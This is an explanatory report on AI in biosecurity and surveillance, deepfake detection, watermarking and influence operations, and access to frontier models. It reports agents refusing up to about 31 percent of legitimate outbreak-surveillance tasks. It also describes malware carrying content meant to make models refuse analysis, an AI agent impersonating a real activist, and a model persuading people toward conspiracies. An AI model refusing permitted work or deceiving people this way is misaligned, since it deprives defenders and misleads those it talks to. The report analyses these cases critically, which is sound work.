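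Developers' assessments of newer models are less comforting. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the corresponding assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, wants independent risk assessments, more tests with human participants and new tests for the novel-weapon threshold. The newest automated test for that threshold that the group knew of dated from May.

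Both findings may be right, because the trial measured what beginners achieved with older models, while Anthropic estimated how much a newer model could help someone with some training. Neither is an estimate of how likely an attack is.

### A repaired gap in the screening of DNA orders

Some protection comes before any outbreak, when DNA suppliers use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. A protein designed on a computer is harmless until someone makes it, and that usually means ordering DNA from a supplier. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz therefore call DNA synthesis a key choke point.

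Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that biosecurity screening software could not reliably recognize some proteins of concern after AI tools had redesigned them. A team from several sectors then wrote and deployed patches, which, according to the paper's abstract, greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the original protein.

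The researchers kept the problem quiet while they worked on it. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and two colleagues took early results to a workshop in October 2023. There, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told them they probably shouldn't distribute the paper. It appeared in *Science* two years later, after the patches were deployed.

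This is much like coordinated disclosure of a software flaw, and the patch gap applies too, because a supplier that hasn't installed the update is no safer than before. Screening also doesn't protect against germs that arise in nature or that someone already has.

### From a sewage sample to an alert

Public health laboratories have monitored viruses in sewage since 1939, when researchers found poliovirus there. Most programs now use PCR, a method that detects one chosen genetic sequence. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* compares it to pressing Ctrl-F to find a word in a document. PCR is fast and cheap, but it can't detect a pathogen unless someone is testing for one of its sequences.

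SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, belongs to CASPER, a network of US laboratories that sequences the genetic material in wastewater without targeting particular pathogens. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples that the network collected between December 2023 and December 2025 at 27 sites serving 13 million people.

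A treatment plant typically supplies a mixture of the wastewater that arrived over a day. The laboratory prepares it in a way that favors viruses but doesn't select particular ones. A sequencing machine then produces reads, each the genetic sequence of one short fragment, usually 100 to 300 letters long. CASPER gets about a billion pairs of reads from each sample.

Software compares the reads with databases of known organisms. As SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* explains, a match to a germ of concern triggers an automatic alert, and a separate program flags reads that show signs of genetic engineering. An analyst then examines the flagged reads and reconstructs the surrounding sequence. If the finding holds up, the network tells the local health department.

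Sampling travelers can give earlier warning of a germ spreading abroad. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, adds that who supplies a sample can matter less than how much other microbes obscure the viruses in it. Airplane wastewater may be better than city sewage in this respect. In early results from a collaboration with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the company Ginkgo, human viruses made up a much larger share of its sequencing reads. SecureBio also sequences nasal swabs in batches, and by March 2026 it had collected more than 16,000 in Boston.

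### Known, growing and unfamiliar sequences

Matching reads to known germs is the easiest task, because a few reads from a dangerous virus can justify a closer look. Matching works less well when a virus has changed. According to *Contrastive Deep Learning for Variant Detection in Wastewater Genomic Sequencing* (2025), methods that compare reads with a reference may systematically miss variants that differ greatly from it.

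A program can also look for sequences that become more common from week to week. If a sequence appeared in 50 reads out of a billion, then in 100, 200 and 400, that pattern would be worrying even if nobody knew what the sequence did. But the pattern takes three weeks to appear in weekly samples, and it can have harmless causes, such as changes in how much stormwater dilutes human waste, or microbes that multiply in the sewer itself. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, as SecureBio's detection team was then called, reported in January 2025 that it had built a tool to detect growth. The tool tracks viruses by comparing them with references, so its users still need to know roughly what they are looking for.

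The hardest task is deciding which unfamiliar sequences matter. In a large collection of reads from US sewage, 41 percent matched nothing in a standard database. At that rate, a billion reads would include 410 million unknowns, presumably nearly all harmless. *Revealing the hidden burden*, a review of wastewater monitoring, notes that thousands of previously unclassified bacterial genomes have been found in sewage, and that it is much harder to predict which new bacteria cause disease than which new viruses do.

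Signs of genetic engineering narrow the search. SecureBio's program once correctly flagged a cytomegalovirus as engineered, but the team still had to find out that the virus was benign and came from vaccine development near one of its sites.

### How many reads it takes

A simple formula determines how much sequencing a program needs:

expected reads = total reads × the germ's share of the sample

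In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sequencing data from earlier studies with local infection rates to estimate the share of wastewater sequencing reads that come from a virus. If 1 percent of a population catches the virus that causes COVID-19 in a given week, that virus should account for between 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ of the reads, depending on the study. A sample of one billion reads would then contain, on average, 240 reads of the virus at the upper end and fewer than one at the lower end. Differences between the sewers and between the laboratories' methods probably both contribute to this 630-fold range.

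Grimm and colleagues then calculated what it would cost to detect a similar virus at one site if an alert required 100 reads in total. In a city of a million people, 10,000 have already caught the virus if it is detected at 1 percent, compared with 100 if it is detected at 0.01 percent. Enrichment, in the last column, uses a kit that captures genetic material from about 40 chosen respiratory viruses before sequencing.

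| Source of the data | Reads needed per week to detect at 1% | Yearly cost at 1% | Yearly cost at 0.01% | Yearly cost at 0.01% with enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (Crits-Christoph) | 430 million | $144,000 | $1.98 million | $69,100 |
| California (Rothman) | 1.7 billion | $271,000 | $7.87 million | $287,000 |
| Ohio (Spurbeck) | 260 billion | $11.8 million | More than $1 billion | Not tested |

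With one billion reads a week, a site like the first would reach the 100-read threshold when about 0.4 percent of the population had caught the virus. A site like the third would not reach it even if everyone caught the virus once. Because sensitivity can vary this much at the same number of reads, a program has to measure it at each site.

Enrichment cuts the cost almost thirtyfold, but only for viruses on the list. Norovirus is not on the list, and enrichment reduced its share to a fifth in one data set and increased it 25-fold in the other. Grimm and colleagues warn that the technique may make a program less sensitive to unexpected germs, which are the reason for sequencing everything. The cost also depends on the germ. Norovirus spreads through feces and is abundant in sewage, so detecting it at 1 percent would cost at most $141,000 a year in any of the three data sets, even without enrichment.

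Extra sequencing to detect an outbreak at 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent would give only about 20 more days of warning if infections double every three days. Infections grow exponentially at first, so a hundredfold increase would take log₂(100) × 3 days. In the cheapest case without enrichment, the extra sequencing would cost another $1.8 million a year at a single site.

Faster handling gives the same kind of benefit. SecureBio reported in March 2026 that CASPER's best time from taking a sample to notifying a health department was seven days. It thinks five is achievable and that heavy investment could eventually bring this down to three, though it was also raising money for that work. At the same doubling rate, infections grow fivefold in seven days and twofold in three. Saving those four days would therefore help as much as sequencing 2.5 times as many reads. Weekly sampling can add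 up to another week, because a virus may arrive just after the plant has taken its sample. (The doubling time is invented, and a slower outbreak would make each saved day worth less.)

### What running programs have found

By March 2026, CASPER had detected measles 21 times. The first detection apparently came from a single infected person in an area with more than a million residents, a far lower infection rate than any in the table. This is consistent with the calculations, because measles is a different virus and detecting a close match to a known virus may require far fewer than 100 reads. The detection may also have been partly luck. SecureBio acknowledges that it can't state the system's sensitivity to measles without knowing how many cases the system missed.

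Sequencing can also reveal which strain is present. In November 2025, CASPER found mumps at a site downstream from an international airport. The sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, which suggested that a traveler had recently been vaccinated. A later sample contained a circulating strain of mumps.

Researchers who sequenced wastewater in Missouri for 18 months found H5N1 bird flu that standard surveillance had not reported, according to a summary on the review site PREreview. *Wastewater sequencing reveals early cryptic SARS-CoV-2 variant transmission*, an earlier study of a university campus and the surrounding county, detected worrying coronavirus variants in sewage up to 14 days sooner than in patients' samples. Its researchers chose in advance which virus to sequence, so it supports wastewater monitoring in general more than searches for unexpected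 pathogens.

Untargeted sequencing has also improved. In 2023, *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* found untargeted sequencing too insensitive to track how viruses change as they spread. CASPER sequences each sample deeply enough to follow coronavirus and norovirus variants across the country, and its data also track trends in influenza and respiratory syncytial virus.

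These results show that sequencing can catch a familiar virus where nobody was testing for it. They don't establish how soon sequencing would catch a new one, because every virus mentioned here was already known.

National programs have wider reach than a research network. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) describes the growth of the CDC's system. The CDC also runs a program that sequences samples from travelers, and the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) reports that the partners had stored several hundred pooled samples from airplane toilets. Adding untargeted sequencing to such programs would be easier than building a second national network, though someone would have to pay for the extra sequencing.

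### What AI adds to the analysis

Researchers have trained models on genetic sequences much as others train language models on text. *METAGENE-1* (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name, built for pandemic monitoring. It was trained to predict the next piece of a sequence, using 1.5 trillion letters of genetic material from US wastewater. The hope is that a model trained on what sewage normally contains will detect genetic material that doesn't belong there.

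METAGENE-1 was tested on identifying which sequencing reads came from human viruses, and scored 93 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best competing model scored 88. However, the researchers labeled a read as coming from a human virus only if existing software matched it to one. The test therefore measures how well the model reproduces the software's matches, and can't show whether it finds viruses the software would miss.

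A second test was closer to a search for unfamiliar germs. The team mixed wastewater reads with human and mouse genome sequences and random strings of genetic letters, then flagged whatever the model predicted poorly. This separated the sources well, with scores between 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1. But a new virus is likely to resemble other viruses far more than it resembles a random string. Human DNA is also a normal, if small, part of sewage, so an alarm set off by it would not indicate danger.

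*ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 genomic models on more than 58,000 viral sequences. The models did worse on groups of viruses that were missing from their training examples and on viruses discovered after those examples. This seriously limits their use for early warning, because the most important virus may be both new and unlike the others. Training on a wider variety of organisms helped more than making the models larger, and retraining one small model on diverse data improved its performance by 67.5 percent. Work continues on newer genomic models such as Evo 2, which *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) applies to metagenomic data.

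General-purpose frontier models can also run the analysis and interpret the results. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 100 surveillance problems with raw sequencing data and no instructions about which method to use. The best agents, running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, solved about half of the problems they attempted. They usually chose suitable software but then picked the wrong reference database or cutoff.

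The agents were worst at flagging anomalies, with an average success rate of 20 percent. When a sample contained a small amount of a dangerous organism, they often dismissed it as part of the natural background. Newer models have replaced those tested and may do better, but the pattern suggests that an AI used to filter signals before people see them could discard signs of a real threat.

The models also refused some of the tasks. OpenAI's models declined 27 to 29 percent in one software setup but only 8 to 9 percent in another, and Anthropic's declined 18 to 31 percent. Bhasin and colleagues left refusals out of the success rates. The agent with Opus 4.8 produced gradable answers for only 83 of the 100 problems, so it solved at most about 42 of the full set. Safeguards against misuse can therefore hinder people watching for outbreaks, just as they hinder security engineers.

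SecureBio already uses frontier models for triage. Its software had begun to flag more reads than the staff could examine. The models now receive each flagged read, along with background information, a search tool and written criteria, and they settle the clear cases. This has cut the staff's workload by about 80 percent.

That is the most practical benefit of AI in any of this work, because it frees scarce experts in a program that is already running. SecureBio's update doesn't report how often the models dismiss a read that an expert would have kept. Because the agents tend to explain away rare but dangerous organisms, the team could have experts recheck a random sample of dismissed reads. It could also add known dangerous sequences to the queue and count how many the models miss.

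AI can also forecast how an outbreak will spread, but only once there is data on the germ causing it. A forecast of next month's hospital admissions, for example, needs estimates of how many people are infected and how fast that number is growing, which surveillance can supply.

### After the alert

An alert is a reason to investigate, but the explanation may be harmless. The vaccine strain of mumps could have been mistaken for an imported infection, and the engineered cytomegalovirus for something much worse. Ruling out those explanations took people with expert knowledge and local contacts. Because nearly everything in sewage is harmless, even an accurate system will raise many false alarms.

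Even when an alert is correct, sewage shows only roughly where infected people are, not who they are. After a measles alert, the health department still has to ask clinics to look for cases, test patients, trace their contacts and vaccinate those who lack protection. Bhasin and colleagues cite New York's response to polio in 2022, when wastewater evidence and a case of paralysis led to an outbreak investigation and a vaccination campaign. The campaign could start quickly because a polio vaccine already existed.

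When a new virus appears, a health department first needs a test for patients. Metagenomic sequencing can supply the genetic sequence that a PCR test should look for, and PCR is then the quickest way to test large numbers of people. SecureBio is discussing how to shorten the time between identifying a new threat and having a validated test in use. Vaccines take much longer, and until they arrive, protection depends on measures such as isolation, masks and cleaner air.

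The value of early detection depends on all of this. If an understaffed health department takes three weeks to confirm an alert, it loses the entire 20-day advantage that deeper sequencing provided in the earlier example. The city would then probably protect more people by spending the extra $1.8 million a year on the health department instead.

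## Detecting fakes and influence campaigns

A suspicious post raises three separate questions: whether AI made it, whether it is false, and whether it belongs to a coordinated campaign. People often treat the answer to one as the answer to all three, which can lead to serious mistakes.

In October 2026, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to a Russian operation that ran a supposed research center in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center's local staff apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing whom they worked for, and that they wrote much of what it published. A perfect AI detector would not have flagged those articles, and a fact-checker might not have either, although they served a covert campaign. Conversely, a company that uses a model to translate its press release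 publishes AI-generated text that may be entirely true. An old photograph with a false caption can mislead people without any AI or coordination.

Detectors and provenance marks address only whether AI made something. Evidence of an influence campaign comes from how accounts behave and from AI developers' monitoring of their own users. To check whether a claim is false, a person or a model with a search tool still has to compare it with evidence.

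### Detectors outside the laboratory

A detector is a model, trained on real and synthetic media, that scores how likely each new item is to be fake. Researchers often summarize its performance as AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors of deepfakes, which are realistic media made or altered with AI. The test items were ones that users of social media and of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, had flagged as possible deepfakes in 2024. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labeled the items by looking for the original source, consulting professional fact-checkers and examining the media for signs of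 AI. They left out any items they couldn't classify.

Nine open-source detectors did very well on the tests in their original publications, but most scored close to chance on the new collection. Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images, although the individual scores they list imply about 41 percent for video. The table shows averages of those scores and adds a newer test, *DF26* (2026), which checked whether video detectors work on generators they have not seen before.

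| Test material | Detectors | AUC on an earlier benchmark | AUC on the new material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from 2024 | Three open-source | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Audio from 2024 | Three open-source | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Images from 2024 | Three open-source | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| DF26 video | Two that analyze movement over time | 0.94 and 0.92 | 0.50 and 0.63 |

Commercial products did better on the 2024 collection. Chandra and colleagues tried 22 models from seven companies, and the best correctly classified 78 percent of videos, 89 percent of audio recordings and 82 percent of images. Contracts prevented them from naming the models, so a newsroom can't use the results to choose one. The audio figure is probably too high, because the labels partly reflect what commercial detectors already catch. When the labelers could not trace a recording's source, they called it fake only if it had audible signs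 of AI and at least two commercial detectors also flagged it.

The researchers estimate that trained human analysts would be right at least 90 percent of the time, because the labelers disagreed on fewer than 10 percent of the items that two of them checked. But two labelers can agree and both be wrong, and the test left out the items the labelers found impossible.

Much of the problem seems to be old training data. Two of the video detectors were about 21 percent less accurate on clips that appeared to come from newer generators such as OpenAI's Sora. Retraining on part of the collection reduced that gap to about 5 percent. The best retrained open-source detectors reached 75 percent accuracy on video and 86 percent on audio, nearly as good as the commercial products. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the companies' advantage comes mainly from their choice of training data. If so, a detector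 needs regular retraining on recent fakes, much as an antivirus program needs updates, and its accuracy when purchased is a poor guide to its accuracy a year later.

Tests from 2026 give no sign that the problem has gone away. *LOGER* (2026), which presents a new image detector, reports results from a competition that used heavily degraded images. Four detectors released by other teams scored between 0.49 and 0.74. General-purpose models without special training did no better than these: GPT-5.2 scored 0.43, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.56, which is about as good as random guessing. Newer models have since replaced all three.

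Benchmark scores have kept rising, but *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of this apparent progress to shortcuts. For instance, a detector may learn that the fakes in one collection differ from the genuine items in ways unrelated to forgery. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison that includes named commercial products, calls the results of earlier tests on real-world material "consistently discouraging". *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and cites audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes. Its authors are evaluating their own detection system, so they benefit if existing tools look weak, but the independent tests support their conclusion.

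### How many flags are correct

Even a detector much better than these would wrongly flag many genuine posts if fakes were rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are fake and that a detector is right 95 percent of the time on both fake and genuine posts. It catches 95 fakes, but it also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine posts. Of its 590 flags, only 95, or 16 percent, are correct.

A platform that automatically removed every flagged post would delete about five genuine posts for each fake. Across a million posts, it would wrongly remove 49,500. For nine in ten flags to be correct while the detector still caught the same share of fakes, it could wrongly flag only about 11 of the 9,900 genuine posts, an error rate of 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent.

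The best commercial image detector in Chandra and colleagues' test shows how misleading a headline figure can be. It was right 99 percent of the time when it called an image fake, and it caught 71 percent of the fakes. But about 63 percent of the images in that collection were fake. Working backward, it must have wrongly flagged roughly 1.2 percent of the genuine ones. Among the 10,000 posts, the same detector would catch 71 fakes and wrongly flag about 120 genuine posts, so only about 37 percent of its flags would be correct. (Rounding in the published figures means that the share could be anywhere from 28 to 54 percent. Ordinary posts may also be easier to judge than the ones people flagged.)

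Human review reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time checks the 590 flags, and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. The reviewer would confirm about 86 of the 95 fakes, but also about 50 of the 495 genuine posts. More than a third of the posts confirmed as fake would still be genuine. Platforms should therefore remove posts only when they have further evidence, such as the original recording used to make the fake. A flag alone can justify a closer look, or perhaps a delay in recommending the post to more people.

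Where people use a detector matters at least as much as its accuracy. The same detector is far more useful to a newsroom that checks only material its reporters already doubt. If 3,000 of 10,000 such items are fake, the detector catches 2,850 and wrongly flags 350, so 89 percent of its flags are correct.

### Marks that record where content came from

A provenance mark avoids guesswork because the system that produces the content adds it. One kind is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content. SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the version of SynthID's text method that future Claude models will use.

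A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice. The result looks just as random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices match it. Anthropic says its tests showed no effect on text quality, and Google DeepMind found no significant difference in users' ratings when it served watermarked answers to some of its users.

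Length matters because each choice is only weak evidence. Suppose each choice is between two words, and the key matches half the choices in unmarked text by chance but 60 percent in marked text. (The real method is more complicated, and these rates are invented.) Unmarked text would produce at least 60 matches in 100 choices about 3 percent of the time, but at least 600 matches in 1,000 choices less than once in a billion times. Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*, reports that the experts who drafted the EU's code on marking settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, below which a watermark could harm quality.

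A detected watermark shows that a particular developer's model probably helped write the text. It doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and it contains no information about the user. The United Nations University notes that false alarms on human writing are less likely than people tend to assume. Text with no detectable watermark may still come from another company's model, an older model, or an open-weight model whose user never turned on watermarking. The watermark is also weaker in factual passages and computer code, because the model has fewer choices of wording.

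The other common kind of mark is a signed record attached to the file. C2PA is an open standard for such records that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. A digital signature makes changes to the record detectable, as it does for a software update. The record shows where a file came from, but a real photograph with a valid record can still have a false caption. The record also helps only while it stays with the file.

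Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a communications team that uses Claude to tidy or translate a press release could end up with an AI watermark on text that people drafted. The risk is small for light proofreading, which adds too few new words to carry the watermark's pattern. A translation does carry it, because Claude chooses every word. Readers who treat the watermark as a sign of falsehood would therefore distrust faithful translations and overlook lies that people typed by hand.

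### The EU's marking duties

The European Union's AI Act now requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video those systems produce in a form that machines can read. The duty began on August 2, 2026, for new systems and on December 2 for those already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Content from before August needs no mark, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

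Organizations that use the systems have a separate duty to tell their audience when they publish a deepfake, or AI-generated text on a matter of public interest that no human has reviewed or taken editorial responsibility for.

The law does not cover ordinary editing. The law firm William Fry reports that the Commission's guidelines exempt grammar correction and translation, but not summaries or paraphrases that change the meaning, style or structure. Anthropic's watermark goes further than the guidelines require because it also covers translations. The company is also applying the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to Europe.

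Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced in June. About 190 organizations had signed it by August, by Anthropic's count. But on the day the December deadline passed, officials were still drafting common technical standards for marks and for making detection work across companies, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). Until those standards exist, a newsroom may have to check a suspicious text against each developer's detector separately.

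The duty will mostly help identify content from companies that obey the law. That is still useful, because much misleading content comes from people who use mainstream tools and never think about marks. But people who see labels everywhere may start to assume that unlabeled content is real. The evidence that labels help is also mixed. Bengio and colleagues found that labeling had not proved effective at reducing manipulation, while a Cambridge researcher quoted in Uuk's newsletter points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. Both can be true if labels make people scroll past content without changing what they believe. In that case, honest users of AI would also lose some of their audience.

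### How investigators find campaigns

A covert influence campaign tries to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Investigators can often recognize one from how its accounts behave, regardless of what they post. On September 11, 2025, supposedly independent news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traced about 70 such sites to a French advertising agency. More than 250 fake accounts, most of them created in June and July 2025, promoted the sites.

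Such patterns can show that accounts act together, but not who pays for them or whether their claims are false. Supporters of a real cause may also post the same message on the same day, so hidden ownership and invented people are better evidence of deception than timing alone.

AI developers can see parts of an influence campaign that social media platforms can't, because operators may ask a model to plan the campaign, write job contracts or polish progress reports to their superiors, sometimes before they publish anything. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operation in Latin America used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, and OpenAI mostly did not see the operators generate campaign content. The reports exposed the operation, most of which a search for AI-written posts would have missed.

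Developers can't see what happens to content after it leaves their systems, or what operators do with other companies' models or with open-weight models on their own machines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform. Developers therefore depend on outsiders and on each other. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a campaign in Kenya, and an investigative group that tracks the Wagner mercenary organization alerted Anthropic to one in the Central African Republic.

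### What the campaigns achieved

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content that stays within one community on one platform) to Category Six. Anthropic's September report covers nine campaigns, and OpenAI published three reports on other campaigns between June and October. The table shows some of these campaigns.

| Campaign | What the operators produced | Rating |
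|---|---|---|
| Kenya, domestic politics | Batches of 50 posts made to look spontaneous | One |
| China, two campaigns on US technology policy | Comments and cartoons from fake accounts | One |
| French advertising agency, clients unknown | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Two |
| Malaysia, commercial election service | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| Bangladesh, in support of the Awami League | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories | Three |
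| Russia, International Burke Institute | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Low end of Three |
| Russia, Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | Four |
| Russia, Latin America | A front research center and fake leaked documents | Five |

The volume of content had little to do with the size of the audience. The French agency's thousands of articles drew almost no visible response from real people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found that most posts in the two Chinese campaigns got little or no engagement. AI makes text easy to produce, but an operator still has to find readers. Anthropic found that campaigns reached the most real people when state media carried the material, as the radio station did in the Central African Republic.

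The Latin American case is the most serious that OpenAI has reported, and the first it has disrupted at Category Five. The operators told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but that claim deserves some doubt because operators have reason to exaggerate their success. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also describes an Iranian operation, which placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. In both cases the operators borrowed credibility from real institutions or built imitations of them, and generating text was a small part of the work.

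The International Burke Institute took the same approach. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined 36 articles on the Institute's website and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere, sometimes crediting the wrong author. One piece on migration named an Australian professor of food science as its author. An AI detector would not have helped, because people had written the originals, but a search for the original text exposed the deception.

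The companies assign these ratings themselves, so the ratings may not be comparable. OpenAI uses Category Three for campaigns that show some sign of reaching authentic audiences. Anthropic gave that rating to the Bangladeshi operation even though it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that carried the videos. The companies also choose which cases to publish and can report only the campaigns they caught, so a low average rating doesn't show that AI-assisted influence campaigns generally fail.

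Reach is also an incomplete measure of harm. In one operation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, an AI agent imitated a real activist and held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The operators also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories. Anthropic rated this operation Category Two, but it could endanger those people even if nobody else ever sees a post.

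### Using AI to answer false claims

Defenders can also use AI to help people judge claims without having to determine who or what made them. On the social network X, volunteers write Community Notes that add context to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. In 2025, X began letting AI systems propose notes too, while people continued to rate them.

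An earlier experiment suggests that AI can help write these notes. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to combine the notes that volunteers had proposed for a post into many new versions. A second model, trained on past ratings, picked the version most likely to appeal to people with different views. Participants preferred this version to the best existing note 75 percent of the time. The experiment measured preference rather than accuracy, so people who rate AI-written notes still need to check the sources.

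The strongest evidence that AI can change people's beliefs comes from conversations. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, using evidence tailored to what each person had written. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model. The conversations about the theories reduced belief in them by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading.

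A 20 percent reduction would take someone from 80 to 64 on a scale of 100, so many participants still leaned toward the theory afterwards. But even a partial, lasting change is notable, because researchers had long thought such beliefs almost immune to evidence. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in another experiment with 955 people. Whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert made no significant difference, which suggests that the effect came from the arguments.

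AI can also use its persuasive skill to promote conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue either for or against theories that participants were unsure about. The model was about as good at raising belief as at lowering it. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to promote the theories, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief. Facts therefore give defenders some advantage, but only if developers make the model stick to them. Corrective chatbots are also hard to put into practice, because few committed believers will seek one out to argue with, whereas participants in these trials had agreed to take part.

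### Censorship and doubt about genuine recordings

Critics worry that governments and companies will use the fight against fakes to suppress opinions they dislike. Buterin's doubt about "info-defense", that people often can't agree on who the attacker is, applies here. For example, one of the Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's June report claimed that data centers were raising Americans' electricity bills. Many real Americans share that concern, the posts linked to legitimate news stories, and OpenAI depends on data centers. The company acknowledges that the debate is legitimate, but a reader could easily get the impression that such complaints are foreign propaganda.

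The best way to protect free speech is to act against the deception and not the opinion. OpenAI had grounds to ban the accounts because their operators posed as Americans, and it would have had the same grounds if the accounts had praised data centers. Companies that ban accounts should publish enough evidence for outsiders to check the decision, and people who lose an account or a post by mistake need a way to appeal. Marks and notes threaten free speech less than removal does, because readers can still see the post and make up their own minds.

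Developers' monitoring also raises a privacy problem. The system that catches a propagandist planning a campaign also processes the conversations of dissidents and journalists. The monitoring would be easier to accept if developers published rules on when staff may read a conversation and what they may pass to governments.

The opposite danger is that people stop believing genuine recordings. A politician caught on video can now claim that AI made it, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested such claims in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians gained support when they dismissed a written report of a scandal as misinformation, but not when they dismissed a video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so people may trust video less today.

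Weak detectors make this worse, because a false flag gives the politician something to cite. At the 5 percent error rate in the base-rate example, a detector would wrongly flag one genuine video in twenty, and a politician who tried several detectors would have more chances of getting a false flag. Newsrooms should therefore not publish a detector's score as a verdict. They can better support a genuine recording by finding the person who filmed it, other footage of the same event, or a signed record from the camera. A missing record shouldn't count against somebody who films a beating on an old phone, because the phone won't produce one.

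## Who gets the strongest models first, and what they should defend

AI developers decide who can use a new model first. If the model can find serious software flaws, that decision affects who has time to fix them before attackers can search for the same flaws. Developers now release such models in five main ways.

| Release | Example | Who can use it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed partner group | Project Glasswing, until October 2026 | About 200 selected organizations | Use the model directly to search their own software |
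| Verified users | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals and organizations that pass a check | Use models with fewer restrictions on security work |
| Findings only | Claude Security, running Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's business customers | Receive flaws and suggested fixes, without access to the model |
| General release with safeguards | Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | Use the model for most work, but not for dual-use security tasks |
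| Open weights | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Anyone with the hardware | Run and change the model without oversight |

Verification programs exist because safeguards also stop defenders. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by the technology company WWT, warns that some attackers now put content in their malware that makes models refuse to analyze it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs both relax the limits for work such as taking malware apart and checking patches. OpenAI grants access in tiers and has argued for wide distribution, whereas Anthropic began with a small group. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach by merging Glasswing with its verification program.

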